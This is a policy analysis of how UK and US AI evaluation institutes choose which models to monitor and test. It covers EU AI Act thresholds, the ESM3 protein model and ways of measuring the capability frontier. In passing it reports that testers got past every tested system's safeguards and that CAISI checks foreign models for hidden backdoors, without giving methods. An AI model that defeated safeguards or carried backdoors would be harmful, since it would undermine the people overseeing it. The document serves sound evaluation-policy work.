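# Which AI models should a national security evaluation institute monitor?

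## What these institutes do and why they must choose

An AI evaluation institute is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and advises its government on what it finds. Most of these capabilities concern national security, such as helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or breaking into a computer network without human help. The UK founded the first institute in November 2023, and the United States soon had one too. Ten countries besides the UK now have similar organisations, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

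None of these institutes has the staff to test everything. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build very large general models that can both write software and discuss virology. Other developers, many of them Chinese, regularly release models that anyone can download. Scientists have also built hundreds of models that work on DNA, proteins or chemicals rather than ordinary text. Few people can judge whether a model would really help someone make a weapon. Each institute therefore needs a remit, meaning the set of models and risks it has to cover, and a rule for deciding which of those models to watch and which to test in depth.

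### Models, weights and safeguards

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a huge table of numbers, called weights or parameters, rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote. During training, a computer runs the model on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to a target, such as the next word of a text or the missing part of a protein. Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training on chosen examples. It can turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, or reverse that change.

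Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Official documents often call such models "open-source", although strictly that term also covers the code and the training data.

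Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are trained into the weights, such as a habit of refusing. Others, such as filters and account bans, operate outside the model and don't apply when someone runs a downloaded copy on their own hardware. Safeguards on closed models are imperfect too. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though the effort its experts needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Institutes therefore often test with the safeguards off, to learn what a model could do for someone who had defeated them.

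A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. For example, the company Scale AI recently made DualChem in partnership with the US centre to help agencies judge risk in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). A high score does not by itself show danger, because a textbook or search engine may offer the same help. Testers therefore also need to measure uplift, the extra ability a model gives a person beyond what other available tools give. Measuring uplift requires human volunteers. In a study by the AI Security Institute, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Writing a feasible protocol does not show that a person could carry it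 out. Methods for measuring uplift are also still unsettled, and the US standards agency is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK body began as the AI Safety Institute, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Ministers said in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that it would focus on "the most advanced current AI capabilities and any future developments" and consider "open-source systems as well as those deployed with various forms of access controls".

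That wording has held up well in tying the remit to what models can do, not to their size or design, and it included downloadable models from the start. But the department did not settle whether "most advanced" covers a model that is the best in the world at one task, such as protein design, and useless at everything else. In practice the institute has leaned towards the narrower reading, which leaves such models out. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 systems, and it described its work as primarily on general-purpose language models, with open-source ones added "where relevant".

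The institute's list of risks has changed more than its list of models. In 2023 the risks included biased outputs and effects on democracy, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government announced in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept some of its research on society, including studies of persuasion and emotional dependence.

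AISI is not a regulator. It takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not certify any system as safe. It also cannot compel a company to hand over a model, which mattered in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access beforehand. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* summarised reports that, later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The safety plans the government set out that month would not change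 the legal position. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

Money is less of a constraint than it was. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes*, the autumn 2026 Budget gave AISI another £120 million and put £165 million into a separate National AI Biosecurity Initiative with its own laboratory. The initiative may in time also handle biological models, which would make it more urgent to decide where AISI's remit ends.

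### The US centre at NIST

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It too started as an AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 its name had changed again, to CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre now makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

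CAISI also assesses the AI systems of foreign adversaries, including whether they might contain hidden backdoors. It therefore has a reason to test a Chinese model that American firms might adopt, even if the model would be no help to a terrorist. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed "biomolecular prediction and design" among the capabilities to evaluate, which could include specialised biology models. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a different NIST programme will test models in genomics, but for performance. A genomics model could therefore go through government testing without anyone checking whether it is dangerous.

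In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements allow it to test models before and after release, in classified settings where needed. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). AISI reports how many systems it has tested, not how many evaluations it has completed, so we can't tell from the two figures which institute covers more. Both figures are also out of date, because each institute has since tested newer models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, objected at the time, saying the centre should publish what it is testing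 for as well as the names of its partners.

It is now unclear who decides that question. In June 2026 White House officials told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. NIST has since posted assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, so the halt was not total. In November two former officials said that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). If they are right, the choice of models could change without any change to the published list of tasks. The centre has little capacity for extra requests, with a budget that AP put at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

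### Four activities, four lists

Much of the argument about which models an institute should "cover" mixes up monitoring, screening, full evaluation and regulation. These differ greatly in cost and in who pays, so a list of models that suits one can be wrong for another.

Monitoring means keeping track of a model's existence, release and likely capabilities, with or without testing it. CAISI's briefings on the state of American and foreign AI are an example. Adding a model takes little more than an analyst's reading time, so the list can run to hundreds and include many that are almost certainly harmless. It should also include unreleased models. In a letter to the prime minister in late November 2026, AISI's leaders warned that companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some (summarized by Inc. Russia).

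Screening is a quick first check that decides whether a model gets a full evaluation. It might be a benchmark run or a careful look at what the developer has published. An institute would naturally screen every monitored model with some plausible route to serious harm. That excludes a model that forecasts crop yields but probably includes a small university model that designs proteins.

Full evaluation means in-depth testing by experts, so the list of models that receive it has to be short. For example, AISI's recent cyberattack test Zero Energy, a simulated company network, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A security company helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. OpenAI's models then solved it the first time AISI used it. The runs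 themselves were cheap, however. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Most of the expense is in making the test and interpreting the results. Once the test exists, an institute can run it on another language model for a few hundred dollars plus some staff time. The same test cannot be used on a protein-design model, so different experts would have to build a new test. An institute's workload therefore depends more on how many kinds of test it needs than on how many models it covers.

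Regulation means binding rules, under which an authority can demand a test or delay a release. The EU AI Office enforces such rules for general-purpose models, but AISI and CAISSI have no such power, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 kept the American arrangement voluntary. A bill that two members of Congress introduced in November would require developers of covered models to give the National Security Agency access for 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, and generally to act on its recommendations before deploying (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). A list used for regulation needs a threshold that developers can check in advance, because a firm whose model is covered loses weeks of sales, whereas an institute that only monitors models can add one on suspicion alone.

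The lists also differ in reach. No American pre-release rule could recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded, but CAISI could still download the model and evaluate it. Conversely, a legislature with authority over Anthropic could have required access to Mythos 5.1, whereas AISI could only monitor it at launch.

### Two ways to be wrong

An institute can leave a dangerous model out of its remit, or it can spend scarce testing on a harmless one. People who work in national security treat the first error as much worse. Users complain about ordinary chatbot faults and the developer fixes them, but a capability that helps with weapons may show up only when someone uses it, and the damage may be permanent. Others are also less likely to catch the mistake, because some of these tests draw on secret knowledge that, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued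 in 2023, only governments hold.

Even a small chance that a model has a dangerous capability can justify testing it. Testing is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that the model has a dangerous capability nobody has noticed, *L* is the harm that an early warning would avert, and *c* is the cost of the evaluation, including the value of whatever other test the staff give up. If *L* is a thousand times *c*, testing is worthwhile when *p* is more than one in a thousand.

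*L* is easy to overestimate, however, because it covers only the harm that a warning would prevent, not everything the model might do. AISI cannot block a release, so its warning helps only if a developer or a minister acts on it. If an equally capable model is already public, a second warning adds little. If the weights are already on thousands of computers, the warning comes late, although defenders can still repair their systems. With a threshold of one in a thousand, far more models would qualify than any institute could test, so the institute would have to rank them by *p* × *L* per week of staff time.

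The harm from a false alarm also depends on the activity. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, as the Hindustan Times reported. That concern is reasonable for reviews that delay a release, but it barely applies to monitoring, which does not delay releases.

The consequences of a false alarm and a miss differ most at the screening stage, where a false alarm leads to one unnecessary evaluation but a miss may mean that no expert looks at the model again. A sensible screen therefore sends many harmless models to full evaluation for every dangerous one, as long as the total stays within what the staff can evaluate in a year.

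## General purpose and systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, includes a rule for identifying AI models that need special scrutiny. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these duties, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

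An evaluation institute could borrow this rule, which covers a model only if it is general-purpose and also poses what the Act calls systemic risk. A model that is not general-purpose is never assessed for systemic risk, however much damage it could do. This seems to exclude biological models.

### When a model is general-purpose

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition applies however the developer releases the model, so it covers both downloadable and closed models. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Act does not define "generality" or set a minimum number of tasks, and it gives no way to count them.

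Developers need something easier to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore set out an indicative test in paragraph 17. A model is probably general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

- Its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, is greater than 10²³.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or it can generate images or video from text.

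Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10²³ FLOP. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because it thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Computer code counts as text. Image and video generators usually have fewer uses, but the Commission included them because their output is varied.

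Paragraph 20 allows exceptions in both directions. A model that passes the test is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails the test can still qualify if it is general enough. Most of the Commission's examples are large models that do one job. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP generates text, so it passes the test, but it isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe. A model of the same size that plays chess or simulates the weather fails the test because it generates neither language nor images.

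The draft guidelines set the compute condition lower, at 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of the smaller models it had used as examples were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. That reasoning is sensible for a law about products on a market, but an evaluation institute has less reason to follow it, because a terrorist could misuse a university's model just as easily as a company's.

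### When a general-purpose model poses systemic risk

The second step depends on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has such capabilities according to benchmarks and other technical methods, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

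Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, benchmark results, the number of users, and the types of input and output a model handles, such as biological sequences.

Few developers can confidently compare their model with the best in the world before they finish training it, so the Act also sets a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if the total compute used for training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the first step. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and, in many cases, for generating synthetic training data. Compute may not be a reliable sign of capability. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large training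 runs in advance, they may have to do this before training is complete. Similar notice would help an evaluation institute keep track of unreleased models.

A developer can try to show that its model does not belong in the top group, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it considers the risk still present and the developer still responsible for managing it. Evaluation institutes reason similarly when they test models with the safeguards off.

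However, the developer can argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission expects the threshold for "most advanced" to rise as models improve. A rising threshold makes sense if the aim is to keep the list short, but it works less well as a measure of danger, because a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, even if the newest models are much better.

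Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so a specialised model cannot pose one. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", which includes the businesses that build products on the model.

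The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the definition of a general-purpose model or the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amending law, lists 11 changes, including later deadlines for high-risk uses of AI and two new prohibitions, but none to the definition or the threshold. The European Commission can adjust the threshold without a full amendment. In May 2026, the Commission's publication page for the guidelines still showed only the July 2025 version.

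### ESM3, a hard case

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. ESM3 works with a protein's amino acid sequence, structure and function. A user supplies part of the description, such as a fragment of the sequence or keywords for the desired function, and the model fills in the rest. People can use it to design proteins that do not exist in nature.

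In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025), Melissa Hopkins, who advises on health security policy at Johns Hopkins University, used the largest version of ESM3, ESM3-large, to test the EU's rule. Hopkins argued that the Commission's guidelines appear to exclude such models even though they might one day do more biological harm than the chatbots the rule covers. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examined the whole ESM3 family and also concluded that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it.

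ESM3-large shows why. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, but according to Hopkins the exemption does not cover ESM3-large, because it is available commercially in the EU. EvolutionaryScale used about 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, ten times the figure in the first step. However, its output consists of protein sequences, structures and functions. Unless a protein sequence counts as language, ESM3-large fails the indicative test, and only the exception for models of significant generality could qualify it. If it did qualify, its training compute would still be a tenth of the second step's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The law would therefore presume nothing about its capabilities, so someone would have to demonstrate them, or the Commission would have to designate the model.

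The smallest version of ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, matters more for security in one respect, because anyone can download it. The two larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, are available only through the developer's interface, which filters requests for safety. Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version used 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP and so easily passes the compute condition. That figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version. For many language models, the Commission recommends this approximation:

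*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the small units that make up a model's training data. ESM3's training data contained 771 billion tokens. A model with 1.4 billion parameters would use about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in one pass through that data, and would need more than 15 passes to reach even 10²³ FLOP. A model with 98 billion parameters would reach 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two passes.

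If this is right, the downloadable version fails both conditions of the indicative test. The version furthest from the EU's definition would then be the one a malicious user could most easily copy and run without filters.

### Two routes into the Act

Hopkins suggested two ways the AI Office could bring biological models under the Act without changing the law. It could announce that protein and DNA sequences count as language, or it could accept that a model can be general within biology.

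The first suggestion relies on the guidelines referring to "language" without specifying human language. Hopkins argued that ESM3-large reads and writes in the language of proteins, where different combinations of amino acids have different meanings. This reading is somewhat plausible, because computer code counts as text although nobody speaks it, and people write protein sequences as strings of letters. But a weather forecast can also be written as a string of digits, and the Commission gives weather models as an example of what is out of scope. The Commission's reason for singling out language also applies poorly to proteins, because a model that generates protein sequences can only produce proteins, while one that generates English can discuss subjects as different as tax law, cookery and virology.

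Winning this argument would also settle very little. The speech-transcription model generates ordinary human language but is not general-purpose, because it does only one job. The developer of a protein model could argue that their model does only one job too. Article 3(63) does not contain the word "language", so a court would have to decide whether the model was general in any case. And the downloadable version of ESM3 would still fall below the compute threshold.

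The second suggestion directly addresses generality and has better support in the Act. The main evidence is recital 98, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law but do not impose duties of their own. Under this recital, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision (learning to predict hidden parts of the data), "should be considered to display significant generality". As Qureshi and colleagues point out, even the smallest ESM3 has more than a billion parameters, and filling in missing parts of proteins is a form of self-supervision.

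Recital 99, however, gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as the typical example of a general-purpose model. This suggests that the drafters had something broader than a protein model in mind, though it doesn't rule out other kinds of model. The Commission doesn't treat size as decisive, since a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could easily have a billion parameters.

ESM3 can generate new protein sequences, predict a protein's structure from its sequence, find a sequence that would fold into a given structure, and predict a protein's function. It seems fair to count tasks by what users want done, and on that basis ESM3 performs several. Someone could argue that the Act doesn't cover ESM3 because these are all one task, filling in the missing parts of a protein, but by that standard a chatbot also has only one task, continuing a text. The Act gives no guidance on whether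 several tasks within one science amount to a "wide range", so this is a matter of judgement.

Hopkins also argued that even narrow biological models should qualify because they work well together. For example, one model might produce a viral genome and another might predict the virus's virulence. This is a good reason to worry about combinations of models, but it does not fit the legal definition. Article 3(63) treats the ability to be part of other systems as a requirement separate from generality. If being useful in a larger system made a model general, almost every model would count as general.

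Article 3(63) therefore seems to allow the Commission to treat ESM3 as general-purpose without obliging it to do so. If the Commission did, it would then have to decide whether ESM3 poses systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues emphasise that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which they take as a sign that the drafters were thinking of biological risks. That is plausible, but the annex applies only to models already classed as general-purpose. The drafters may have been thinking of a language model that can also read DNA. The annex is more helpful on what to compare ESM3 with. It refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output, which suggests comparing ESM3 with other protein models rather than with chatbots, since ESM3 cannot write sentences.

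Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies:

- The Commission could interpret "generality" more broadly and then designate ESM3.
- It could revise the guidelines, for example by dropping the language condition or by adding a test of generality within a field.
- The EU could amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

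They consider designation the easiest option in the short term, and would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. Hopkins also favours new guidelines, because case-by-case decisions could be inconsistent and would miss any model that nobody brought to the AI Office's attention. The Commission could revise the guidelines on its own, but they are not binding, and a developer that disagreed could go to court. An amendment would solve the problem properly but take much longer.

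### Why require generality at all?

ESM3 is hard to fit into the Act because the Act makes generality a condition. One reason for that condition is that harm from a general-purpose model can spread widely. Thousands of businesses may build products on the same model and depend on its developer to tell them what it can and cannot do. A fault in the model can then appear in all those products at once.

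Breadth also makes harm harder to predict. The developer of a weather model has a good idea of what people will use it for, but nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model can do. The Commission decided that listing the tasks that would make a model general was not feasible.

Requiring generality also has a practical advantage for an evaluation institute. It limits how many models are on the list and how many kinds of test the institute needs, and new kinds of test are the main expense.

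Narrow models are not necessarily less dangerous than general ones. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, a definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Breadth plausibly raises the probability, because a model that can do many things has more ways to cause harm and usually has more users, but it has much less to do with severity. For example, a model that could only predict which mutations would help a virus evade a vaccine would be narrow, but it might contribute to a pandemic if misused.

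Hopkins makes a similar distinction. Chatbots might enable more people to carry out a biological attack, while biological models might make an attack far more destructive, for example by showing how to make the 1918 influenza virus more transmissible. Hopkins was describing what such models could do in future, and researchers disagree about how much they add to the danger now. But if they do become dangerous, the consequences will be no less serious because the models are narrow. Their narrowness might even make them easier to screen, because the ways a model of viral mutations could cause harm are fairly obvious in advance.

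The EU may still be right to keep the condition in its law, because too broad a definition would burden companies that have done nothing dangerous. A company whose model falls into the top group has to evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, and can face a large fine if it doesn't.

An evaluation institute doesn't impose legal duties on a developer when it picks a model to test, so it doesn't need a definition that would hold up in court. Suppose a small company fine-tunes a large language model on virology papers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company normally takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. This threshold spares many harmless businesses from paperwork, but an institute that heard about the virology model would want to examine it even if the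 fine-tuning took only an afternoon on one computer.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act preserves member states' powers over national security, so a member state could give its own institute a much longer list of models to monitor than the AI Office has. The UK and US institutes are outside the EU's system.

One drawback of using a wider definition than the law's is that it includes models whose developers the law doesn't require to give officials access. The AI Office can demand documents about a general-purpose model and carry out its own evaluation. If ESM3 falls outside the law, an institute can still download the smallest version, but it would need the developer's cooperation to test the largest without its safety filters.

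### Systemic risk and national security risk

The two kinds of risk overlap, though either can exist without the other. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the systemic risks that companies should assess.

Suppose a leading general-purpose model becomes so persuasive that thousands of online lenders use it to talk customers into loans they cannot afford. This risk could well count as systemic, because it comes from the model's advanced capabilities and reaches the public through the many businesses that build on the model. But the model does not help a terrorist or a hostile state, so a consumer protection agency would be better placed to deal with the risk than a national security institute.

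Suppose a hostile navy has a small model that can only detect submarines in sonar recordings. If the model could locate the submarines that carry the UK's nuclear weapons, the damage to national security would be enormous. It would still pose no systemic risk in the EU's sense, because it is not general-purpose and no other business builds on it. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

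An evaluation institute could do little about the sonar model either, because the navy would keep it secret and finding out about it would be a job for the intelligence services. The downloadable version of ESM3 currently seems to fall outside the systemic-risk category in EU law too, but an institute could download and run it within a day.

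## The capability frontier and how it is measured

The EU's rule and AISI's founding document both refer to the "most advanced" models or capabilities, but neither specifies how far behind the best a model can be and still qualify. "Frontier", the usual term for such models, is just as vague.

### Three meanings of "frontier"

A model may count as frontier if it exceeds a fixed level of ability, comes within a certain distance of the best existing model, or is the best at one thing. Five invented models show how much the choice of definition matters. Scores are not comparable across columns.

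| Model | General ability | Hacking | Protein design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 170 | 160 | 40 |
| Birch | 164 | 172 | 35 |
| Cedar | 155 | 150 | 30 |
| Dogwood | 138 | 125 | 20 |
| Elm (a protein model) | no score | no score | 95 |

If an institute sets the threshold for general ability at 150, Alder, Birch and Cedar are frontier models. If it instead includes every model within 10 points of the best general score, Cedar drops out. If it takes the best model in each column, the list is Alder, Birch and Elm, although Elm has no general score.

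A year later, a company releases Fir, which scores 182 for general ability, 185 for hacking and 45 for protein design. The fixed-level list grows to four models, the list of models within 10 points of the best shrinks to Fir alone, and the domain leaders are now Fir and Elm. Birch is missing from two of the three lists, though it is as dangerous as before. The EU's rising threshold has the same fault. A fixed level has the opposite fault, because no model ever leaves the list and there are soon more models than the staff can monitor.

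For national security, it is usually best to start with the domain, because the harm comes from particular abilities. The capability frontier is then the best performance that any existing model reaches in a given domain at a given date, so each domain worth checking has its own frontier.

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a similar definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration places highly capable general-purpose models at the frontier, "as well as relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Both kinds must match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". The UK government's own definition for the summit, quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, had covered only general-purpose models.

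The declaration is hard to apply. A narrow model presumably has to match the best in its own field, but the text doesn't specify this. It is also unclear whether "today" means November 2023 or the day someone applies the definition. In November 2023, GPT-4 had the highest score, 126, on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Less than two years later, the smallest version of GPT-5 scored 141. If "today" means November 2023, almost every serious new language model is now at the frontier.

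Others define "frontier model" differently. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, defines frontier models as the most advanced models at a given time and lists seven, each from a different company. The list includes DeepSeek V4 but omits Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, two other Chinese models that scored slightly higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on Epoch's index. In its charts, CAISI applies the term to any model that beats every earlier one from the same country, so a Chinese model can qualify while trailing the best American models by months.

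### From many benchmarks to one score

To measure how far a model is from the frontier, testers need a common scale. Averaging percentages works badly, because 80% on an easy benchmark may mean less than 40% on a hard one, and few models have taken all the same tests. CAISI uses a simple form of item response theory, a method that originated in testing people. It treats each model as a student with a certain ability and each benchmark task as an exam question with a certain difficulty. The chance of success depends only on the gap between the two. If *A* is the model's ability and *D* the task's difficulty, then on the scale of CAISI's charts:

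odds of success = 10^((*A* − *D*) / 400)

A model rated 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving any given task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the weaker model has a 50% chance, or odds of 1, the stronger one has odds of 10, or about a 91% chance. A 10% chance becomes about 53%, and a 90% chance becomes about 99%. Chess ratings use the same 400-point convention.

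Model ability and task difficulty can't be observed directly, so CAISI estimates them by finding the values that best fit a grid of results by model and task. If every model had attempted every task, the ranking would follow the weighted number of successes. The method helps most when results are missing. CAISI keeps some older benchmarks in the calculation, which link new models to old ones that were never run on the new tests.

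One weakness is the assumption that each model has a single ability, which implies that skill at mathematics and skill at hacking rise together. Another is the small amount of data. CAISI's calculation covered 35 models, whereas an exam may have thousands of students. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six popular benchmarks and found that the estimation tools able to handle large benchmarks can rank models unreliably when there are few models or when abilities are clustered or skewed. The simulations did not use CAISI's data, so they are a reason for caution but don't show that its rankings are wrong.

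### Reading a lag off the line: DeepSeek V4 Pro

A lag is the time between the release of a frontier model and that of a later model that matches it. CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date, then fits a straight line through the American models that set a new national record. A Chinese model's lag is the time between the date the line reached that model's score and the model's release. For example, if the line rises by 50 points a month and reached 1,000 in January, it was at 900 the previous November. A Chinese model released the following September with a score of 900 therefore lags by ten months.

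DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out on 24 April 2026. A week later CAISI (2026) published an evaluation that put it about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI tested nine benchmarks in five domains:

| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
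|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
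| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |

The merged scores were 1,260 for GPT-5.5, 999 for Opus 4.6 and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times higher. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

Most of that gap comes from three benchmarks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro is more than 30 percentage points behind GPT-5.5. They are CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles; PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language; and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. On the other six benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro is within seven points of GPT-5.5.

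PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public, so DeepSeek cannot check the questions or the marking. This is a concern because CAISI, which ran the tests, belongs to the government of a rival country. Private tests are useful because a model may have seen public questions during training, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty setup. These steps largely answer the suspicion that it picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad.

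It doesn't settle whether the mixture was fair. CAISI gave each domain equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning in the table, so ARC-AGI-2 counted for about as much as the three mathematics competitions together. The lag would probably have been shorter if science and mathematics had carried more weight. But DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI has since described as public, though CAISI estimated that score from only some of the puzzles.

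Epoch's index is a better check because it comes from another organisation and combines 41 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch's trend line passed 149.2 in mid-July 2025, which gives a lag of about nine months. CAISI's figure therefore looks sound as a measure of general ability.

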